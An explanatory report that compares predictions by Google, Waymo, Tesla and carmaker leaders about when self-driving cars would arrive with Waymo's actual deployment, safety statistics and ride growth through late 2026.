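# Self-driving car forecasts and how Waymo's progress compared with them

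## What counts as a driverless taxi, and what Waymo has deployed

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and watch traffic in place of a human driver. Google began work on one in 2009. That project became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Waymo now runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. From about 2012, leaders at Google, the electric carmaker Tesla and older car companies predicted when cars would drive themselves, many of them naming years around 2020.

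Whether those forecasts were wrong depends on what counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. If a demonstration is enough, they arrived in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office in Austin, Texas, with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2017) calls this trip the first of its kind on public roads. A service opened to the public in one city, Phoenix, in October 2020. Service across many cities came only in 2025 and 2026, and cars that can drive anywhere do not exist. A forecast of "2020" was therefore five years too cautious by the first definition, exactly right by the second, and five or six years too hopeful by the third, and it remains unfulfilled by the fourth.

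### The terms

The usual scale of automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 car drives itself with no human backup, but only in set places and conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 and no Level 5 car yet exists, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Drivers can already buy Level 2 systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise, which require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

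"Driverless" here means that no person in the car is ready to take over, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that members of the public can hail. A safety driver is an employee in the car who watches the system and can take control. When Waymo (2018) opened its first paid service, Waymo One, its own trained drivers supervised the cars, so the rides were commercial without being driverless. The distinction matters for judging forecasts, because a safety driver can rescue a car from mistakes that the passenger never notices. (The rescue is not certain either. In Atlanta in January 2026 a safety driver for the smaller company May Mobility fell asleep with a hand resting on the wheel, and the car, unable to steer, hit a fire hydrant.)

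A robotaxi's service area is the mapped zone where it may run, on permitted roads and in permitted weather. Carscoops reported in 2020 that Waymo's driverless area in Phoenix covered 50 square miles, and that the company planned to cover 100 with an operator aboard. Reaching the edge of a service area can leave a car stuck. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami said construction had pushed a Waymo to the limit of its zone, where it braked abruptly and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck removed it, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

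Remote assistance is advice from staff outside the car when it is stuck or its software cannot determine what to do. For example, a car might send an employee a question about whether a half-blocked street is passable. These staff do not drive the car. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) describes cars that no human controls, "either in the vehicle or remotely". But remote staff have been part of the design from the start, and Waymo partly credits them for its ability to expand.

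### From one suburb to fifteen metro areas

By November 2017, after eight years of work, Waymo's test cars had covered 3.5 million miles on public roads with a person at the wheel. That month, Waymo began testing some cars without anyone at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. It launched a paid service in December 2018, with safety drivers, for a few hundred people who had already been riding as volunteers. For most of 2020, only 5–10% of rides were driverless, and the passengers on those rides had signed non-disclosure agreements. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to its public customers in Phoenix, and over the following weeks to people who downloaded the app (Waymo, 2020).

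The launch dates of Waymo's next two cities depend on what counts as a launch. In San Francisco, IIHS dates the start of driverless service to 2022, while Waymo dates its commercial operations to August 2023. Waymo dropped the waiting list, which nearly 300,000 people had joined, in June 2024 (Waymo, 2024). In Los Angeles, IIHS dates the start to 2023, and paid rides began in 2024. In November 2024, Waymo let anyone hail a car across nearly 80 square miles of the county (Waymo, 2024). The last date for each city best matches what most people mean by a taxi service. By that standard, San Francisco, Waymo's second city, came more than three and a half years after its first.

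Growth then became fast. The 2023 and 2025 figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the last column shows the calculated time for each doubling.

| Month | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | about 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

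Waymo's weekly rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months on average. But percentage growth slowed over that period. Waymo added 200,000 weekly rides in the first eleven months and 250,000 in the next eleven, which looks more like linear growth than exponential growth. eWeek had noted that at the earlier rate Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026, but it reached half that number.

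The mileage figures also suggest that Waymo's growth has slowed. Its cumulative driverless total rose by 43 million miles in the last quarter of 2025, from 127 million in September to 170 million in December, and by about 50 million in the second quarter of 2026. These figures exclude the newer cities, so they understate the growth, but probably not by enough to account for the slowdown.

Waymo's fleet now has about 4,000 cars. In July 2026 the company was preparing driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and in August it opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston. By November it was carrying passengers in 15 metro areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo is a large taxi business, but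 it does a very small share of American driving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and at its mid-2026 pace, Waymo's driving in its five main cities accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000.

### Why a good demonstration is far from a service

Five years passed between Mahan's ride and the public service in Phoenix, partly because it takes a lot of driving to show that a self-driving car is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far such a car would have to travel to show that it was as safe as a human driver.

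Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, its developer needs a clean run so long that a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of managing it. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 gives Fn ≈ 3.0. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so:

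n ≈ 3.0 / 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Google had 55 cars when the report came out, and they had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test and would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles.

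By the same formula, a demonstration of 100 miles without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates worse than about one in 33 miles. Human drivers average about 1.3 million miles per reported injury and 92 million per death. The reliability gap is the difference between a system that usually works and one that is safe enough to run unsupervised. It comes up later as a possible lesson for forecasts about AI.

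Injury rates take far fewer miles to measure than death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. A statistical comparison requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, compared with 275 million without a death. Waymo had driven 3.5 million supervised miles by November 2017, which would have been slightly too few even if no injuries had occurred.

Besides road miles, developers can use evidence from simulation and scenario tests, as Kalra and Paddock recommended. By 2017, Waymo's software was driving more than 10 million simulated miles a day. However, it is hard to determine how well simulated miles substitute for real ones without driving real miles.

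### What 271 million miles have established

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. The comparison is limited because RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, covered by NBC Bay Area, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in a multi-car collision in San Francisco. Understanding AI notes that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind while it was pulling into a parking lot, landed in front of another car and died. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the period covered by the mileage count. Police said another car struck the man first and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

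By these accounts, another vehicle started the collision each time. But the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include these cases too. At the national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles, and two known deaths are too close to three to show a difference. The test requires 275 million miles if there are no deaths, and about 580 million if there are two. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

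There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that means roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. Crashes that cause serious injury or death are down 95%, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

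These are Waymo's figures about its own product, and they depend partly on judgement. Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The IIHS study is an outside check on an earlier, smaller record of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It excluded minor crashes that a human driver would not have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

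Understanding AI reviewed reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, each serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo may have been at fault, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

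All of this applies only to the roads where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who caution that these are pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall. The crash comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to judge.

### The limits in late 2026

Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways this year. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective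 steps, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo responded that the closure incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then suspended all its freeway rides, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt to freeway rides in 2026, and the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The cars can still drive on city streets. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

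None of this changes the cars' classification. A Level 4 service that stops using freeways is still Level 4, because Level 4 has no minimum number of roads for a service area.

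## Forecasts by Google and Waymo leaders

### Sergey Brin, 2012

On September 25, 2012, Governor Jerry Brown visited Google's headquarters to sign a bill that let companies test self-driving cars on California's roads. Google had about a dozen of them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). He expected many Google employees to test the cars within a year, and the general public to get them "several years after that".

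Reporters at the event gave different deadlines. The Los Angeles Times' *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California* gives Brin's estimate for safe operation on public streets as "a handful of years". In MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), he predicts that the cars will be commercially available within a decade. Brin's forecast therefore set deadlines of September 2017 for people to experience the cars and September 2022 for a commercial product.

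By September 2017, nobody could hail a driverless car. Steve Mahan had ridden in one, and volunteers near Phoenix were riding with safety drivers, so Brin was right if those rides count as people experiencing the technology. But he had mentioned the general public, who had to wait until October 2020 and could then hail one in only one metro area. That was three years later than the five-year forecast and two years earlier than the ten-year one.

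Google's evidence in 2012 was 300,000 miles of self-driving without an accident. By the formula in RAND's report, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only accident rates worse than about one in 100,000 miles. Human drivers average 1.3 million miles per reported injury. Google's record was too short to support a forecast date, and its cars had people at the wheel to prevent accidents. Brin also said he expected self-driving cars to be "far safer than human-driven cars", and the injury figures since then have confirmed this.

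### Chris Urmson, 2015 to 2019

Chris Urmson, who directed Google's self-driving project, made the company's best-known forecast at the TED conference in March 2015. He said his eldest son was 11 and could take his driving test in "four and a half years", and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*). That put the deadline in the autumn of 2019.

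The remark was a joke, but it expressed a real goal. In the same talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson called the driver the "least reliable part of the car". His project wanted to remove the driver entirely, while some carmakers were adding driver assistance a step at a time. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) describes the aim as a car that can take any passenger to a destination at the press of a button. The press turned the remark into a forecast. ITPro's headline, *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*, gives no sign of the joke, although the article follows the remark with "joking aside".

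In October 2015, a reporter asked Urmson when people would be able to buy a self-driving car. He indicated about four years and said of his son, who was then 12, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Fortune (2015) noted that most car executives expected a commercial self-driving car to take a decade or more. Urmson was describing a goal, but he was answering a direct question about timing, so it is fair to hold him to the date.

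Urmson's forecast did not come true. In the autumn of 2019, members of the public could hail a driverless car only after joining a small group of testers, and Waymo still sells rides rather than cars. In an interview that year, Urmson admitted that his time frames had been wrong before and said that his son had turned 16 about a month earlier.

Urmson's forecasts had changed long before then. At the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2016, he said that newspaper readers would see estimates of "maybe three years, maybe it's thirty years" (The Next Web, *Great Techspectations*, 2016). He thought both could be right, depending on where people lived. The festival asked on its page for the talk how the cars could be "both three and 30 years away" (SXSW). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some* (2016), this was the first time Urmson had given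 such a late date or said that early versions might be limited to certain places and weather. He suggested starting with sunny places and wide-open roads.

Urmson's range of three to thirty years was so wide that it was nearly impossible to get wrong. More usefully, he correctly predicted the order in which places would get the cars. Waymo started in the Phoenix suburbs, which are sunny and have wide roads, and ten years after the forecast its main cities still get little or no snow. The early end of the range was too optimistic, since even Phoenix took four and a half years.

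Urmson left Google later in 2016 and co-founded Aurora, which develops self-driving software. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, he predicted self-driving services in certain communities within five years, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*. In a June 2019 Slate interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he said he expected small-scale deployment of "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years and thought it would take 30 to 50 years for the cars to be everywhere. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who keeps a public record of technology predictions, cited the 30-to-50-year estimate as a sign that executives were backing away from their earlier dates.

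The five-year forecast was accurate. In May 2024, a month before the forecast's deadline, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. A year later it had 1,500 cars giving about 250,000 rides a week, or 167 per car. At that rate, 50,000 rides would need about 300 cars. The actual fleet in May 2024 was probably larger, because a new service uses its cars less, but it was well within Urmson's range.

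Urmson later told Business Insider that his prediction had come true. That is fair if he meant the small fleets he predicted in 2019, but not if he meant the remark about his son, because he had already conceded that its deadline had passed. A teenager in San Francisco today may well manage without a license, but Urmson's son turned 16 when there was no self-driving service for him to use.

Urmson's forecast of 30 to 50 years points to between 2049 and 2069, and it may prove too cautious. Waymo now drives very roughly one in 16,000 of the miles that Americans drive, so its share would have to double 13 times to reach half. Its weekly rides most recently doubled in 11 months. If its mileage kept doubling at that pace, it would reach half in about 12 years, around 2038. Growth will probably slow well before then, and "everywhere" is a stricter test than half of all miles. But reaching half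 by 2049, the early end of Urmson's range, would require doubling only about every 21 months.

### John Krafcik and the orders of 2018

John Krafcik, who had run Hyundai's American business, joined Google's project in 2015 and led Waymo until 2021. In November 2017 he announced that Waymo was driving cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. The announcement accurately described current operations, but it also made a driverless public service sound close, and that service didn't open for almost three more years.

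In March 2018, Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Pace electric cars to its fleet over the next few years, enough to make about a million trips a day. Jaguar would build them in the first two years of production, and they would start carrying passengers in 2020. Two months later, Waymo and Fiat Chrysler announced an order for up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans. Both numbers were maximums, so Waymo broke no promise by buying fewer, but companies do not usually announce orders for up to 82,000 vehicles if they expect to need only a few thousand. The million daily trips is Waymo's most precise forecast from this period.

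Waymo retired its minivans in 2023. It took its last shipment of Jaguars in 2025, when it had 1,500 cars and planned to add 2,000 more, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*. Even if all 3,500 cars were Jaguars, Waymo took less than a fifth of the maximum order.

The number of trips fell further short of the 2018 statement than the number of cars did. The table compares that statement with the figures for late 2026, when about 4,000 cars of all models were making just over 500,000 paid trips a week.

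| | 2018 statement | Late 2026 | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20,000 | about 4,000 | 20% |
| Trips per car per day | 50 | about 18 | 36% |
| Trips per day | 1,000,000 | about 71,000 | 7% |

Waymo has a fifth of the cars forecast, and each makes about a third of the trips forecast. Problems with money, factories, permits or safety might delay a company in adding cars, but the forecast of 50 trips a day per car looks like a mistake from the start. Even a car in service 24 hours a day would have only 29 minutes for each trip, including the drive to the passenger, charging and cleaning. Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, and nearly half of its miles there had no passenger aboard. At those averages, 50 trips would take about 400 miles of driving a day, or 17 miles an hour for 24 hours without a stop.

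Krafcik sounded much more cautious at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in November 2018. He said it would be decades before self-driving cars were everywhere, and that "autonomy always will have some constraints". Some headline writers turned this into a claim that Level 5 cars "will never exist", which goes further than what he said. Level 5 covers only conditions that a human driver could manage, so a Level 5 car could still have constraints, such as having to stop for a blizzard that no person could drive through. Krafcik may have doubted that Level 5 would ever arrive, but the quoted sentence does not show whether he did.

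Krafcik's statements in 2017 and 2018 are compatible. The driverless cars he announced in 2017 were a few vehicles in one suburb. When he spoke in 2018 of decades of waiting, he meant the whole country, where even 82,000 vehicles would have been fewer than one in 3,000 of those on the road. His general statements have held up so far. Waymo's cars still work only inside service areas, and since November 2026 they have had to stay off freeways. The forecast that failed gave numbers for how large the service would be in the early 2020s.

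### A million rides a week by the end of 2026

Waymo's current leaders have set a target that is due this month. Tekedra Mawakana, the co-chief executive, said that by the end of 2026 people "should expect us to be offering one million trips per week" (Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) describes the company as "on a path" to that number. In February 2026 Mawakana repeated the forecast on Bloomberg Television, this time as more than a million paid rides a week in the United States alone (Claims Journal, 2026).

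Waymo could reach the target only if its growth sped up. It was giving about 400,000 rides a week in early February, up 60% from April 2025, and needed to grow 150% in the next eleven months to reach a million. Growth sped up at first. The company announced 500,000 weekly rides in late March (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*).

The official figure has not changed since. Alphabet gave no weekly number on its earnings calls in July and October, and on November 17 a Waymo spokesperson still said "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI. If Waymo were close to a million weekly rides, it would have good reason to announce passing 700,000 or 800,000. However, Waymo chooses when to publish new figures, so an old one does not prove that growth has stopped.

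California provides better evidence because its Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to file trip data every quarter (CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the filings up to September. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, and 50% more than in September 2025. But the weekly rate was only 8% above the peak in April, and rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3% below the second quarter's total.

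These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole country. In April, California's 330,000 weekly rides were about two thirds of the official national total of 500,000, which left 170,000 for all other states. If that share had held, the national total in September would have been about 540,000. The newer cities have probably grown faster than California, but even if rides outside the state had doubled since spring, the total would be only about 700,000. For the total to reach a million with California at its September level, the other states would need 643,000 rides a week, nearly four times as many as in spring.

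Mileage looks more encouraging. Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, which FutureSearch takes as a sign that rides have grown too. The California filings give reason to doubt that inference. In the third quarter, Waymo's miles in the state rose 18% while its rides fell, and the share of miles with no passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests several possible causes: a fleet growing faster than demand, cars moving into new territory, and the aftermath of a halt to freeway driving that began in May.

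Waymo's previous halt to freeway driving ended in July. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and recovered in September after the cars had returned to freeways. Waymo has now stopped freeway driving again (Aguilar Prieto), and rides may fall again. Storms in the Bay Area later interrupted service for about two days in late November.

FutureSearch expects the next official figure, due in late January or early February 2027, to be about 650,000 rides a week. It gives a 10% chance of a figure above 880,000 and calls a million "highly improbable". Even that may overstate the original forecast's chances, since the earnings call comes about a month after the deadline. Waymo probably has around a 1% chance of giving a million paid rides a week on December 31. If its national rides grew at California's yearly rate of 50%, they would double in about 20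 months and reach a million a week near the end of 2027, a year late.

### 20,000 cars by the end of 2027

In October 2026, Semafor's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that Waymo would use part of a new $5 billion loan to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) gave an interim goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The plan comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter and Waymo has not announced it, so it shows less about what the company's leaders publicly predict than Mawakana's forecast does.

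The interim goal of 8,000 cars matches the target of a million rides a week, since each Waymo car makes about 125 paid trips a week. But the company's recall filings in November covered only 4,488 vehicles, up from 3,871 in June, an increase of about 120 a month. To reach 8,000, Waymo would need to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year. With 4,488 cars, each would have to make almost 32 trips a day to reach a million rides a week.

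Reaching 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would require adding nearly 1,200 a month, about ten times the recent pace. Waymo may be able to manufacture enough cars. According to its *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025), its Arizona plant will be able to build tens of thousands of cars a year at full capacity. A new Hyundai model is also due to join the fleet this month. Waymo met its last fleet target. In May 2025 it planned to reach 3,500 cars by 2026, and it had passed that number by June 2026.

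Finding passengers for the cars may be harder. Each car made about 24 trips a day in the spring of 2025 and makes about 18 now, or 16 if all the recalled vehicles are in service. With each car making fewer trips, Waymo has less reason to buy 15,000 more, unless new cities, airports and a return to freeways bring in more riders. Waymo will more likely than not miss the 2027 date. If it meets the date, it will have as many cars as it described in 2018, about five years later than planned. At today's 18 trips per car, the fleet would make 360,000 trips a day, a little over a third of the million that Waymo expected from the Jaguars.

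## Forecasts by Elon Musk and the carmakers

### Musk's dates, 2015 to 2019

Waymo's leaders mostly forecast a taxi that would work inside a mapped area. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecast that cars his customers already owned would drive themselves almost anywhere, which was a harder goal.

In December 2015 Elon Musk told Fortune, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years." In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch". No Tesla made the trip by then. In May 2019 he promised a coast-to-coast drive by the end of that year, and missed that deadline too. Around New Year 2026, eight years after the first deadline, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported crossing the country without intervening, though he sat at the wheel ready to take over.

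In February 2019 Musk said on a podcast run by the investment firm ARK Invest that Tesla's self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, adding, "That is not a question mark." He expected that by the end of 2020 an owner could fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination. On April 22, 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day, he made his best-known forecast: "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road."

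Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. It gave its first paid rides in Austin in June 2025, with about ten cars and an employee in the front seat of each, according to Hudson Labs, which makes research software for investors.

### Which step failed

Musk reached a million by counting customers' cars. Every new Tesla had cameras and a computer that he said were enough for full self-driving. He said Tesla would send the software to the cars over the internet once it was ready, and owners could then rent them out through a Tesla ride network when they weren't using them.

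Musk's forecast was about right on the number of cars. Tesla delivered roughly 867,000 in 2019 and 2020, and had already sold several hundred thousand others since late 2016 with cameras and a computer it could replace. The software was the first obstacle. In October 2020 Tesla released a test version to a small group of owners, who had to supervise it constantly. No Tesla could safely drive without supervision, so Tesla could not send owners an update that would let their cars do so.

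The hardware was inadequate too, but this took much longer to emerge. About 4 million cars have HW3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019. In April 2026 Musk admitted that it cannot support unsupervised driving. He gave a new reason at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He said HW3 can move data in and out of memory at only about an eighth of the speed of its successor, AI4, although Tesla had designed it to reach a third. He blamed a component from an outside supplier and said it looked like a hardware defect. The site estimates that HW3 runs at about 40% of its advertised memory speed.

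The HW3 cars that Musk was counting in 2019 cannot become robotaxis unless Tesla replaces their computers. But the HW3 computer does not explain the missed deadline, because customers' cars with the better computer still need an attentive driver. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, now expects unsupervised driving to reach those cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

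Musk treated the hardware as settled and made forecasts only about the software. However, nobody could know how much computing power unsupervised driving would take until somebody had written software that could do it. Tesla announced in October 2016 that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for unsupervised driving. It replaced the computer in its cars in 2019 and made the same claim for the new one, but was wrong both times.

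### A scored list of Musk's predictions

Hudson Labs collected 151 public predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026, from earnings calls, interviews, presentations and posts. It gave each one a deadline, converting phrases such as "a couple of months" into dates, and judged in July 2026 whether the prediction had come true by then.

The list's first three years, up to January 2022, include 11 predictions about self-driving ability or robotaxis, of which 10 failed. The one success was a forecast, made eight days ahead, that the test version would come out on October 20, 2020. Musk's other forecasts from those years did somewhat better, with 7 successes out of the 33 that Hudson Labs could score. Many of those that failed also missed by much less. Tesla fell 450 cars short of a forecast of 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and the Cybertruck came about two years late.

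The count of ten failures out of eleven slightly overstates the evidence, because several are the same forecast with a new deadline and so are not independent mistakes. Hudson Labs also took "feature complete" to mean unsupervised driving, while Musk explained in January 2020 that he meant a car with some chance of getting from home to work without intervention. By that weaker standard, the test version of October 2020 arguably fulfilled his 2019 "feature complete" forecast ten months late, but his forecast of a million robotaxis failed even on a generous reading.

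### What Tesla runs now

In early November 2026 Tesla was giving rides with no employee in the car in seven cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* adds San Antonio to the cities served by November 19. Tesla also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but drivers supervise the cars there because of California's rules.

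Tesla's robotaxi fleet has more than 1,300 cars, about a third as many as Waymo's. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites that count from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public data and sightings by riders. The count includes the supervised Bay Area cars, and Tesla has not published the number that run without an employee.

Tesla probably has between about 500 and 1,300 cars that carry passengers with no employee aboard. The rough minimum comes from the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Some cities have very few cars. In October, Tesla had only 34 to cover its Houston zone, according to Lambert's (2026) *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence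 expansion*.

On December 3, Musk told shareholders that Tesla's staff still move stuck Cybercabs remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). This goes beyond the advice Waymo's remote staff give.

Tesla's driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles by late July and over a million by September 3, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). By the end of September the total was almost 2 million, 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Even without an injury, that is only about half the distance needed to compare the cars with human drivers.

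On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether that included supervised miles. The driverless total had been growing by about 19% a week, and at that rate it would have reached 9.6 million by then. Most of the 10 million miles could therefore have been driverless, but the growth trend isn't enough to confirm this.

### The case for Musk

Musk's 2019 forecast depended on regulators approving the robotaxis, which he expected to happen in some places within a year, though not everywhere. Regulation does not explain why Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, since Arizona allowed Waymo's that year and Tesla had no driverless system for any state to approve. Regulation does limit Tesla in California today.

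A better defense is that Tesla's supervised system has become popular and much more capable. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% from a year earlier. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), Tesla began releasing version 15 on November 21 and says it handles critical safety situations 25 times as well as the previous version.

Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement but gives no starting point. If, for example, the old version made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, the new one would make one every 250,000 miles. Human drivers average 1.3 million miles per reported injury. A system can therefore improve enormously and still need a driver, as version 15 does.

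Musk was also right to insist that a car could drive itself with cameras and without lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo uses to measure distance. Many engineers had doubted this. Tesla's cars now carry passengers that way with nobody at the wheel, although their safety is unproven. Musk also said on Autonomy Day that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed", but Waymo, which relied on it, has the largest service in the country.

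Musk's 2019 plan to turn customers' cars into robotaxis through software could still work with newer cars. Tesla's robotaxi fleet has grown from about a dozen cars to 1,300 in just over 17 months, doubling every two and a half months. At that rate, it would reach a million around the end of 2028, eight years later than he forecast. New Cybercabs alone almost certainly won't sustain that growth, because Tesla's Texas factory has capacity for somewhat more than 125,000 a year. Reaching a million soon would also require customers' cars, and so depends on the unsupervised driving software that Tesla now promises for 2027.

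### The carmakers' deadlines

In 2015, Fortune reported that most car executives expected a commercial self-driving car to take a decade or more, which meant 2025 or later. Nissan had already named 2020. Over the next two years, several other companies announced dates much earlier than most executives had expected.

| Company | Forecast | Type of automation | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
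| Nissan, 2013 and 2016 | Several "Autonomous Drive" models by 2020 | Highway assistance, then city junctions, with a driver in the car | Hands-off highway driving in Japan, with the driver watching |
| BMW, July 2016 | "Highly and fully automated driving" in production by 2021 | Self-driving on highways, then Level 4 or 5 city fleets | A new electric car with Level 2 assistance |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Level 4 in a limited area | A few cars with safety drivers |
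| Lyft, September 2016 | Most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Level 4 across much of its market | A few supervised cars; it had sold its self-driving unit |
| Uber, 2016 (internal) | 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019, driverless service in 13 cities by 2022 | Level 4 in many cities | No driverless service; it sold its unit in 2020 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Level 4 in limited areas | Tests with safety drivers |

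Nissan came closest to meeting its forecast, largely because it promised the least. In January 2016 the Renault-Nissan alliance said its cars would handle city intersections without driver intervention by 2020. They did not, but Nissan's highway system went on sale in Japan in 2019. In Level 3 driving, the driver can look away but must take over when asked. BMW first offered it in Germany in 2024, only on motorways and at up to 60 kilometers an hour.

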